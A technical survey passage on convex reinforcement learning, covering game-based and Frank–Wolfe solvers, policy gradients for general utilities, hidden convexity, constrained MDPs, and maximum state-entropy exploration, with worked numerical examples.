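The result is a game between a policy player, who chooses $d$, and a cost player, who chooses $\lambda$. The order of play does not affect the value because the expression is linear in $d$ and concave in $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $f^*(\lambda)$ is constant, so the policy player only has to minimise $\lambda\cdot d$, which is the standard reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda$.

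### Playing the game

The algorithm, which Zahavy and colleagues adapted from a 2017 method by Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang, repeats two steps and then averages:

1. The cost player looks at the occupancies of all earlier policies and picks a cost vector $\lambda^k$.
2. The policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on the reward $-\lambda^k$ and returns a policy with occupancy $d^k$.
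3. After $N$ rounds, the algorithm returns the average occupancy $\bar d = \frac1N\sum_k d^k$.

For the first step, the simplest rule is "follow the leader", which picks the costs that would have done best against all earlier policies. These costs are the gradient of $f$ at the average occupancy of those policies. Online mirror descent instead moves the costs a little from their previous values. In the second step, the policy player can either find a best response by solving the new problem completely or improve its current policy a little.

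In an example with a choice between two states, L and R, the aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited state, and the first policy goes to L with probability 0.9. Up to a constant, the reward for a state is $-\ln d$, where $d$ is its visitation probability, so a rarely visited state has a higher reward. The policy player always plays a best response.

| Policies so far | Average share of L, R | Entropy | Reward for L, R | Next policy |
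|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.11, 2.30 | Always R |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.80, 0.60 | Always L |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.37 | 0.657 | 0.46, 1.00 | Always R |
| 4 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.692 | 0.74, 0.64 | Always L |
| 5 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.680 | 0.54, 0.87 | Always R |

After $n$ policies, the average share of L is within $0.4/n$ of one half, so the entropy of this average approaches its maximum of 0.693. The individual policies do not converge. Each one after the first has an entropy of 0, so keeping only the latest policy after round 1,000 would leave an agent that always goes the same way.

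To achieve the average occupancy of the stored policies, the agent can draw one of them at random before each episode and follow it throughout. It can also use the stationary policy with the same occupancy, if it can compute one. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state generally gives a different occupancy, because the policies reach each state with different frequencies. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) note in *ReLOAD* that averaging the parameters of deep networks is ineffective.

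### Regret and sample size

A player's average regret is the difference between its average loss over the rounds and the loss it would have had with the best single choice in hindsight. Write $\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda) = \lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)$, and suppose the policy player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon_N$ and the cost player's at most $\delta_N$. Then

$$f(\bar d) = \max_\lambda \frac1N\sum_k \mathcal{L}(d^k,\lambda) \le \frac1N\sum_k\mathcal{L}(d^k,\lambda^k) + \delta_N \le \min_d \frac1N\sum_k\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda^k) + \varepsilon_N+\delta_N.$$

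The equality holds because $\mathcal{L}$ is linear in $d$, and the two inequalities follow from the definitions of regret. Since $\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda^k)$ is at most $f(d)$, the last minimum is at most the optimal value. The average policy is therefore within $\varepsilon_N+\delta_N$ of the optimum. Common algorithms have regrets proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so running a hundred times as many rounds reduces the error to a tenth. A policy player that always finds the best response has no regret, so in the L and R example all the error comes from the cost player.

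These regret bounds assume bounded costs, but entropy violates this assumption because $-\ln d$ grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) adds a small constant inside the logarithm. With a constant of 0.01, the reward for a state the agent has never visited is 4.6 instead of infinity.

The number of samples this needs depends on the policy player. If it solves a new problem each round, each more accurately than the last, Zahavy and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^3$ or $1/\epsilon^4$ for a final error of $\epsilon$, depending on the cost player's regret. The bound grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$ if the policy player uses UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with its data and can keep learning when the reward changes.

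The comparison is less favourable than it looks because both bounds assume that the cost player knows the occupancies. In practice, it must estimate them, and using new data in every round brings the total back to $1/\epsilon^3$. Zahavy and colleagues conjectured that reusing old data would restore $1/\epsilon^2$. According to Lin and colleagues, Bianca Marin Moreno and colleagues reached that rate in 2025 for episodes of fixed length with small, finite sets of states and actions.

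### When the objective is not convex

If $f$ is not convex, the game is still well defined, but the maximum over tangents gives the convex envelope of $f$, the largest convex function that never exceeds $f$. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the value of the game is then a lower bound on the best achievable value of $f$, and $f(\bar d)$ is an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the policy is nearly optimal.

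The bounds need not be close. Suppose the agent should commit to one of the two states, and the designer minimises $f = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of L. Both deterministic policies score 0, the optimum. The convex envelope is 0 for every $p$, so the cost player can set all costs to zero, which leaves the policy player free to choose any policy. If it mixes evenly, it scores 0.25, the worst possible value. The gap between the bounds of 0 and 0.25 is a sign that something may be wrong, but it does not help to find a better policy.

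Learning diverse skills has the same problem. DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains several policies, or skills, so that a classifier can tell them apart by the states they visit. Without its additional entropy terms, DIAYN maximises the average divergence in the table, which is convex in the occupancies. With two skills, one optimum sends the first to L and the second to R, and another swaps them. Both score $\ln 2$, but averaging them makes both skills go to L half of the time, which scores 0. The gradient of the objective is still a usable reward, and is essentially the one DIAYN uses, but the guarantee for the average no longer holds.

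### Frank–Wolfe steps

If the cost player uses follow-the-leader and the policy player plays best responses, the game becomes the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for quadratic programming. At each step, the algorithm replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, finds a corner of the polytope that optimizes this approximation, and moves part of the way there. In a convex MDP, each corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can find it.

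Hazan and colleagues apply the method with two subroutines, one that finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward and one that estimates a policy's state distribution. Each round adds a new policy to the mixture with weight $\eta$ and multiplies the weights of earlier policies by $1-\eta$. This removes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap to the optimum but adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$, because the tangent only approximates the objective. With a suitably small $\eta$, the number of rounds needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $\beta/\epsilon$, where $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes.

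The bound does not explicitly include the number of states, but for entropy, $\beta$ depends on the constant inside the logarithm, which has to shrink as the number of states grows. With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem guarantees convergence to within that error only after about 25 million rounds, each of which solves a reinforcement learning problem. As the L and R example suggests, actual progress can be much faster, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the method converges than as an estimate of how many rounds it needs.

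A "fully corrective" version recomputes the best weights for all the policies found so far. In the example, it needs one round, because weights of 5/9 on the first policy and 4/9 on "always R" make the shares exactly equal. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Finding the weights requires good estimates of every stored policy's occupancy.

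### Policy gradients for general utilities

Storing a growing collection of policies is inconvenient, and a gradient method can avoid it by changing a single policy gradually. For a utility $F$ and a policy with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}\, \nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a).$$

If the partial derivatives were fixed rewards, this would be the ordinary gradient of expected reward. The agent can therefore estimate its current occupancy, use the gradient of $F$ at that occupancy as the reward, take one policy gradient step with that reward held fixed, and recompute the reward. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) states the result in this form. Zhang and colleagues had earlier derived the gradient as the solution of a separate optimisation problem based on the Fenchel conjugate.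 Their convergence guarantee requires solving that problem exactly at every step, which Zahavy and colleagues criticised as impractical.

For L and R, the gradient with respect to the probability of L is the difference between the two rewards, which starts at −2.20. With a step size of 0.1, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.68, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.54. It settles at one half because the rewards depend on the current policy instead of the average of all earlier ones, and each step changes the policy only a little.

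Q-learning cannot do this. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, explain that its equation describes the best policy for the current reward, which is not the best policy for the nonlinear objective. At a probability of 0.9, it would jump to "always R". (The pseudocode in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* also updates its values with the best next action, as Q-learning does, although the paper's theorem needs the values of the current policy.)

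Milosevic and Scherf argue that nonlinear objectives add no new kind of difficulty for the usual deep actor-critic methods. These methods already make small, local improvements and settle for local optima, and a local improvement needs only the gradient of the utility at the current policy. How to measure a small step matters more. The gradient is a good approximation only while the occupancy changes little, so they measure steps by their effect on occupancy. Changing the action in the first state of a maze may redirect every later visit, while the same change in a remote corner has almost no effect. In a single small demonstration on a 5 by 5 grid, their method came close to the optimum when asked to make two policies as different as possible while keeping their combined behaviour close to a given one.

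### Hidden convexity

A concave function of occupancy need not be concave in the policy, which is a complication for the gradient method but not for the game. Hazan and colleagues prove this for entropy using a process with six states and two actions. From the start, the agent goes to U with probability $x$ and otherwise to V. From U, it goes to A with probability $y$ and otherwise to B. From V, it goes to C with probability $z$ and otherwise to B. The following numbers illustrate the effect on the entropy of the final state.

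| Policy | $x, y, z$ | Shares of A, B, C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3, 1, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Second | 2/3, 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of the action probabilities | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |
| Average of the occupancies | 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |

The first two policies are optimal, but the entropy drops along the straight line between them. Interpolating linearly between their occupancies instead gives a curved path of policies along which the entropy does not drop.

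A gradient method can still find the global optimum. On the straight line from a suboptimal policy's occupancy to an optimal one, a concave utility rises from the start. If small changes in occupancy require only proportionally small changes in the policy, the utility also rises from the start along the corresponding path through the policies, so the suboptimal policy is not a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues call this property hidden convexity. They prove that every point where the gradient method could stop is globally optimal if policies and occupancies correspond one to one and the correspondence is smooth enough in both directions.

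For a table of action probabilities, these conditions hold if an episode can start in any state. This matters when, for example, a reward is behind two doors, and an agent opens the first with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$, so its expected reward is $xy$. If the agent never opens either door, changing one probability alone gains nothing, so the gradient is zero and the agent is stuck at the worst policy. If some episodes start between the doors, the agent first learns to open the second door, and then opening the first raises its expected reward.

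*Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) gives a minimal example of the same failure. Minimising $-x^2$ between 0 and 1 becomes a convex problem after the substitution $u=x^2$, but a gradient method that starts at $x=0$ stays there. The paper also cites a function from outside reinforcement learning that has hidden convexity and a single minimum. From one starting point, every descent method needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to lower the function's value by 75%. A method guaranteed to reach the global optimum can therefore be too slow to be useful in practice.

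For exact gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $1/t$. Even for ordinary expected return, the best known bound for their type of gradient method had been proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. But the constant in the new bound contains the square of the largest ratio between the optimal policy's share of time in a state and the probability of starting there. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, that factor can reach a million. For noisy gradients, Fatkhullin and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$, or as $1/\epsilon$ if the hidden problem is strongly convex.

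Common ways of representing policies violate the one-to-one condition. For example, a softmax policy makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a parameter, so adding the same number to all parameters in a state leaves the policy unchanged. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) replaces the condition with a weaker one that allows many parameter settings for the same policy, but still assumes that the parameters can represent every policy. No such guarantee is known to cover the deep networks used in practice, and Milosevic and Scherf expect only a local optimum for these networks.

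### Estimating occupancy in large problems

All these methods need the gradient of the utility, which requires estimating the occupancy. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* argues that this is no harder than estimating action values, since an occupancy is only an average. That is reasonable for a small table of states. In a large problem, most states appear once or never in the data, so counts are little help in identifying which states the agent neglects.

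*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) fits a parametric distribution, such as one given by a neural network, to the visited states by maximum likelihood. The bound on the estimation error depends on the number of parameters, not the number of states. The bound assumes that the chosen family can represent the true visitation distribution well, which is hard to check.

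Lin and colleagues instead assume that the transition probabilities have a simple structure,

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

where the features $\phi$ and $\psi$ are known and only the matrix $M$ has to be learned. Their algorithm estimates $M$ and the occupancy, computes the reward from the utility's gradient, and adds a bonus for uncertain transitions so that the agent also explores regions it knows little about. Many earlier analyses had assumed that the agent could already evaluate every state accurately.

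If the algorithm collects new trajectories in every round, the number it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. A second version collects one trajectory per round and reuses all the old ones. Because earlier policies produced the old trajectories, simple averages would give the wrong occupancy, so the algorithm estimates it step by step with regressions. The number of trajectories then grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as for ordinary rewards in this setting, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Given suitable features, this extends to large state spaces the rate that Zahavy and colleagues had conjectured.

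### Constraints and fixed penalties

A constrained MDP asks for the highest expected reward subject to limits on other expected sums, such as energy use or collisions. Because the reward and the limits are all linear in occupancy, it is a linear programme. (That holds if they share a discount factor. Belomestny and colleagues let each constraint have its own, in which case a single occupancy measure is no longer enough.)

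Designers often replace the limit with a penalty, and subtract $\mu$ times the cost from the reward. In the Low–High example with the scarce part, the agent may take B in at most half of its episodes, so the best policy takes B with probability 1/2. With a penalty of $\mu$ per part, B earns $1-\mu$ and A earns 0:

- If $\mu<1$, the agent always takes B and breaks the limit.
- If $\mu>1$, it never takes B.
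- If $\mu=1$, all policies are equally good, including "always B".

Knowing that the correct penalty is 1 does not help, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constraint may require a random one. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it does help. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a similar example in which the optimal probability is 2/3. A fixed penalty does work when a deterministic policy is the only optimum, for instance when the limit is so loose that it has no effect.

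A curved penalty can make a randomised policy the unique optimum. Zhang and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the cost nears its limit. Maximising $q + \beta\ln(\tfrac12 - q)$, where $q$ is the probability of B, gives $q = \tfrac12-\beta$ for a small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the agent takes B in 45% of episodes, five percentage points below the limit. In their test on a frozen-lake grid with obstacles, giving the barrier more weight led to fewer collisions and less reward.

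The other remedy is to let $\mu$ vary, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. This is the same game as before, with a cost player that controls one number per constraint. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also describes this approach. Zahavy and colleagues extend the approach to limits on convex functions of occupancy, such as a maximum distance from an expert's behaviour.

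As in the L and R example, the average may converge while the current policy does not. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable, so a standard learning curve would not have shown this alternation.

Moskovitz and colleagues explain the oscillation with a simpler game, in which one player minimises $xy$ over $x$ and the other maximises it over $y$. Ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 circle the solution at (0, 0) and move about 0.5% further away each time. "Optimistic" steps use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path inwards. Both players must use them, so adding an optimistic penalty to an unchanged learning algorithm is not enough. They prove that the last policy converges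 when the gradients on occupancies are exact, and their version for neural networks improved on strong baselines in difficult control tasks.

### Uncertain objectives

The adversary in these games can also represent real uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a designer knows that one of the states L and R pays 1 and the other 0, but not which. A policy that goes to L with probability $p$ and to R otherwise has a worst-case return of $\min(p, 1-p)$, so the only optimal choice is $p = 1/2$. This worst-case return is a concave utility, even though each possible reward is linear. Conversely, the Fenchel formula shows that maximising any concave utility is equivalent to maximising the worst-case total against an adversary who picks the reward, where the total is the return plus a constant that depends on the reward picked.

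*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers utilities with uncertain parameters. For example, a designer might know roughly which features of a state matter for exploration but expect them to drift after deployment. The agent maximises its utility under the worst parameters in a given set. Constrained MDPs are a special case in which the uncertain parameters are the penalty weights, provided that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint.

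The simpler algorithm takes several gradient steps to find the worst parameters for the current policy, takes one step to improve the policy, and repeats. The proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the adversary's parameters. This excludes the constrained case as it stands, because its objective is linear in the weights. The algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, but this point may not be a global optimum. A second algorithm adds terms that keep each step close to the last one and drops the concavity requirement. Experiments on safety training for a language model and on exploration with drifting features showed the predicted convergence.

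### In what sense reward is enough

The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* is accurate as a statement about algorithms. Any method that solves the standard RL problem can serve as the policy player, so a team with a good learning algorithm for robots or games does not need a new one for exploration or imitation.

It does not support the reward hypothesis, which concerns goals, and the paper's lemma on stationary rewards counts against that hypothesis. In the algorithm, $f$ still defines the goal, and the rewards are instructions that the cost player revises during training. In the L and R example, someone who looked at the rewards after the second policy would conclude that the designer prefers L, but one round later would conclude that the designer prefers R.

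After a long run, the two rewards are almost equal and no longer favour uniform exploration. To reproduce the behaviour in a new agent, the designer has to give it $f$ or the trained policies.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a changing reward is still a reward. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute a similar reading to Csaba Szepesvári, who in 2020 examined what the hypothesis implies for constrained problems. Under this reading the reward is no longer Markov, because the reward for going to L depends on what earlier policies did, which the agent's state does not record.

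## Exploration by maximising the entropy of visited states

A robot that arrives in a new building before anyone has given it a task can still prepare by finding out where it can go. Maximising state entropy is a convex objective for this situation. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, its state entropy is

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \ln d_\pi(s).$$

With $S$ states, the entropy $H$ is at most $\ln S$, which the agent reaches only by spending equal time in every state. The exponential $e^H$ can be read as the effective number of visited states. It is 50 for an agent that divides its time equally among 50 states, even if there are a thousand others.

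Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give two reasons to want such a policy. It can be the starting point for learning a later task, and it can find rewards so rare that an agent trained from scratch might never find them.

### Action entropy and novelty bonuses

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, also maximises an entropy, but it is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), which applies the algorithm to insurance, describes the objective as reward plus a bonus for randomness:

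$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t \big[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)) \,\big].$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Up to a constant, the bonus is the penalty of Jhaveri and colleagues with a uniformly random reference policy. It depends only on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, so a modified Bellman equation still holds, whereas state entropy has no such equation.

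Maximising one entropy can lead to the opposite behaviour from maximising the other. In a corridor of 50 states, let "forward" move the agent one state along and "back" return it to the start. Two policies compare as follows over a long run.

| Policy | Action entropy | State entropy | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Forward to the end, then back | 0 | 3.91 | 50 |

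The random agent spends half of its time in the first state, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. In 1,000 steps, its longest run of forward moves is typically about nine, so it sees about ten of the 50 states. Reaching the last state requires 49 forward moves in a row, which would take about $10^{15}$ steps on average. If the action-entropy bonus is the only reward, this random policy is optimal. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning requires infinitely many visits to every state, which can be impossible in large spaces even with random actions.

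Novelty bonuses do draw the agent down the corridor, because they give more reward for states it has rarely seen. These bonuses can use visit counts if the states are discrete, while in continuous spaces a common substitute is the error of a model that predicts observations (*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, 2026). A count bonus depends on the agent's past and shrinks with every visit, so it guides learning but doesn't define a best long-run policy. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), for every policy a count bonus adds up to infinity over an endless run and averages zero per step, so neither the total nor the average can rank policies. State entropy is a property of the policy itself and can rank them.

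### Planning and density estimation

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method. It alternates between estimating how often its current mixture of policies visits each state and planning for a reward that is higher in states that the mixture visits less often. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it must do both from samples.

Density estimation is the simpler step. The agent runs the mixture many times, stops each run once discounting makes later steps negligible, and records the discounted share of time spent in each state.

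For planning, the agent keeps a table of observed transitions. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. For all other states, the planner assumes that the agent would stay there forever and collect the highest possible reward. The resulting plan is either nearly optimal in the real environment or soon leads to an unknown state, where the agent tries the action it has tried least. The agent can reach unknown states only a limited number of times. The table contains no rewards, so it remains valid when the reward changes in the next round.

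With $A$ actions and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of episodes this needs grows, apart from logarithms, as

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{S^3}{\epsilon^6}.$$

This is polynomial but enormous. With 100 states and an error of 0.1, the second term alone is $10^{12}$. It is so large because the smoothing constant inside the logarithm has to shrink as $S$ grows and $\epsilon$ falls. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025), have much better rates. The $1/\epsilon^2$ guarantee of Lin and colleagues also covers entropy, as long as the smoothing constant stays fixed.

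*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids the repeated density estimates. Its method, EVE, derives a reward from the long-run visitation distribution and finds the policy through an eigenvector calculation instead of running one policy after another. A further iteration removes the effect of a regularising term without ever lowering the entropy. In deterministic grid worlds, EVE explored about as well as methods that run their policies. Those tests do not measure how it would perform with random transitions or camera images.

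Hazan and colleagues tested their algorithm on three simulated control tasks. They divided the states of a car in a valley into 90 cells and those of a pendulum into 64. The third task used a four-legged robot called Ant, with soft actor-critic as the planner. Instead of maximising entropy, they minimised the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\Vert\,d)$, which gives a reward of $1/(S\,d(s))$ for a visit to $s$. If the agent visits one state a hundred times less often than another, this reward is a hundred times larger for the rarer state, whereas the entropy reward, $-\ln d(s)$, is larger by only 4.6. The state entropy rose from round to round in all three tasks. As its mixture gained policies, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. The only comparison was with random actions, a weak baseline.

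Ant also shows the limits of counting. Its state has 29 dimensions, which the researchers reduced to the position on the ground and five random combinations of the other 27 values. The resulting grid still had about 194 million cells. Each density estimate used 100,000 steps, so it could cover at most 0.05% of the cells.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates

One can also estimate entropy from the distances between visited states, without any grid. Take $n$ visited states in $D$ dimensions, and let $r_i$ be the distance from state $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $r_i$ around the state contains about $k$ of the $n$ points, so the density there is roughly $k/n$ divided by the volume of the ball, which is proportional to $r_i^D$. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density:

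$$\hat H = \frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln r_i + \text{constant}.$$

The constant depends only on $n$, $k$ and $D$, so an agent can raise the estimate by visiting states far from their neighbours. The agent can therefore receive a reward of $\ln r_i$ for each visited state, or $\ln(1+r_i)$ to avoid infinite penalties when two states coincide. For four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the distances to the nearest neighbour are 1, 1, 1 and 8, so $\ln(1+r_i)$ is 0.69 for each of the first three points and 2.20 for the last.

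Distances between raw camera images mean little, since a small turn of the camera changes every pixel. Methods therefore usually compress each image into a short vector and measure distances between vectors. According to *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), some methods learn the encoder that produces these vectors, while others use a neural network with fixed random weights. RE3, which Younggyo Seo and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses fixed random weights, so it needs no extra training and its distances do not drift while the agent learns. *Explore Beyond the Boundary* rates RE3's exploration as competitive.

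Most of the evidence for maximising state entropy comes from pretraining. Mutti and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 in which agents pretrained this way needed fewer samples to learn later tasks.

Work in 2026 extended the approach to teams. If two robots always move together and divide their time equally among three rooms, each has the maximum entropy of $\ln 3$. Their joint position also has an entropy of only $\ln 3$, whereas independent movement would give $\ln 9$. A joint objective would reward them for splitting up, but it would not measure how much each robot contributed. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards* proposes rewarding each agent for its contribution.

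### Features, noise and harmful states

Entropy depends on what counts as a separate state. Take the choice between L and R, and put a lamp in R that shows one of $k$ colours at random. If the state includes the colour, a policy that goes to L with probability $p$ has entropy

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln k,$$

which is highest when the agent goes to R with probability $k/(k+1)$. With four colours that is 80%. If the state leaves out the colour, it is 50%.

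Both answers are valid, because the designer has to decide what the agent should cover. Hazan and colleagues let the designer state this decision explicitly by choosing a target distribution $Q$ and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\Vert\,Q)$. A target of 1/2 for L and 1/8 for each colour in R restores the even split. Nobody can write down such a target for camera images, so the encoder in effect determines what the agent covers. A weakness of these methods is that a random encoder determines this arbitrarily.

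The lamp also illustrates a second objection, that noise attracts the agent. If R contains a screen with 1,000 random patterns, the agent goes there 99.9% of the time and learns nothing from it. An obvious remedy is to exclude from the state whatever the agent cannot influence. To this end, Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues in 2020 trained an encoder to predict which action led from one observation to the next.

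That helps with the screen, but influencing observations is different from gaining information. In the main example of Viteri and colleagues, an agent permanently sets a machine to one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, with digits and colours that respond to the agent's buttons by a known random rule. An agent that inspects loses nothing by missing the display, because it could generate equivalent output itself, but an agent that plays cannot recover the missed answer, since an alarm that has been silent so far may still ring later. Yet playing is optimal under a reward for influence over observations, under a reward for surprising observations, and under a count bonus over any horizon of at least 64 steps.

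Maximising state entropy fails in a separate example with three states. One action would reveal an unknown fact about the environment, but every policy that maximises state entropy instead takes an action that leads to a random state, then stays there. This is because the revealing action always has the same result in any given environment, while the other action spreads visits over different states from run to run.

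A better reply is to reward the agent for information about which of several possible environments it is in. Known randomness then gives no reward. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible environments that all have positive prior probability, a policy whose observations are strictly more informative than another's gets a higher total undiscounted information reward. The measure of information matters, because two plausible rewards for changes in belief are higher for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same three and a fourth at once. The designer also has to supply the possible environments and their probabilities, which is hard when the agent is a robot with a camera.

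The third objection is that uniform coverage includes places where the agent should not be. If one of ten cells is the edge of a staircase, the entropy-maximising robot spends 10% of its time there. Because the entropy objective is defined on occupancy, the designer can add a limit on occupancy, or a penalty for exceeding it, as Lin and colleagues do for safety. Limiting the edge to 1% of the time and dividing the rest equally among the other cells lowers the entropy only from 2.30 to 2.23. A target distribution with little weight on the edge has a similar effect.

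This limit works well if the designer knows the dangerous states in advance, but exploration is most useful when nobody knows them. The limit applies to the final policy, so it does not by itself keep the robot safe while it learns. Because occupancy is an average, a robot that spends every hundredth day at the edge of the stairs also meets the limit.

### The average of many episodes and each single episode

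The same ambiguity affects entropy. Suppose an agent starts each episode at a junction, visits L or R, returns to the junction and then visits L or R again. Only the visits to L and R count. One agent flips a coin to choose each visit, and another always visits both L and R. The table gives their scores on three aims, first calculated from the visits in all episodes together and then calculated for each episode and averaged.

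| Aim | Coin flips, all episodes together | Coin flips, mean of single episodes | Both places, by either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per visit, if R pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Squared distance from an expert who visits L and R equally | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The coin produces LL, LR, RL and RR equally often. Half of the episodes (LL and RR) therefore have an entropy of 0 and the other half have an entropy of 0.69, but over many episodes L and R are visited equally often.

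Jensen's inequality explains the gap. Let $\hat d$ be the visit frequencies in one episode, whose expectation is $d_\pi$. For any concave $F$,

$$F(d_\pi) = F\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,]\big) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat d\,)\big].$$

For a convex cost, such as the distance from an expert, the inequality is reversed, so the overall average again scores better than single episodes do on average. For entropy, the gap equals the mean divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat d\,\Vert\,d_\pi)$ between one episode and the overall average. It is zero only if all episodes have the same frequencies. With a linear $F$ the two sides are always equal, so standard reinforcement learning does not need to distinguish between them.

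*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) reviews the usual convex objectives. Only expected reward and limits on expected costs mean the same under both readings, while exploration, imitation and the discovery of diverse skills change meaning. The paper also lists CVaR, but the CVaR of the return is not a function of average occupancy, so the many-episode reading cannot express it.

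They also bound what a designer can lose by optimising the many-episode objective when the score will come from $n$ episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the episode length and $L$ limits how steeply the objective can change. The loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound says little about its actual size. For three states, ten steps, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is 25 at $n=100$, although entropy cannot exceed 1.1. It falls below 1 only after about 64,000 episodes. Entropy itself also has to be smoothed before the bound applies.

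In the example, the mismatch disappears much faster. The coin-flipping agent averages 0.67 when the score pools visits from just ten episodes. The many-episode objective is therefore right for pretraining, where a learner pools data from thousands of episodes. The single-episode objective is right for a robot trained in simulation that will search one real building once, or for a trading strategy that will be run on only one market history.

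### Memory and rewards on histories

The best stationary policy for single-episode entropy flips a coin at the junction. A step counter would help, because the agent could plan to go left first and right second. But if the first side is chosen by chance, the agent has to remember which one it visited.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity* proves that this holds in general. Some deterministic history-dependent policy always maximises single-episode entropy, while a policy without memory has to randomise wherever the best action depends on the past. Randomising lowers its expected entropy by the probability of a wrong choice times the entropy lost, which at the junction is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.69 = 0.35$. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to all concave objectives. Every history-dependent policy still has a stationary counterpart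 with the same occupancy, but the two can differ in single-episode entropy because it also depends on which visits occur together.

The single-episode objective needs memory, but a reward on histories can express it because it is the expectation of a function of the trajectory. The agent receives $F(\hat d\,)$ when the episode ends and nothing before then. Many-episode entropy violates independence, so even a reward on full histories cannot rank policies by it, although stationary policies are enough to maximise it.

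The agent needs to remember only its current state and the number of times it has visited each state, because the order of past visits does not affect entropy. For three states and ten steps, there are 66 possible combinations of final visit counts, compared with 59,049 sequences. For 20 states and 20 steps, there are still about 69 billion combinations.

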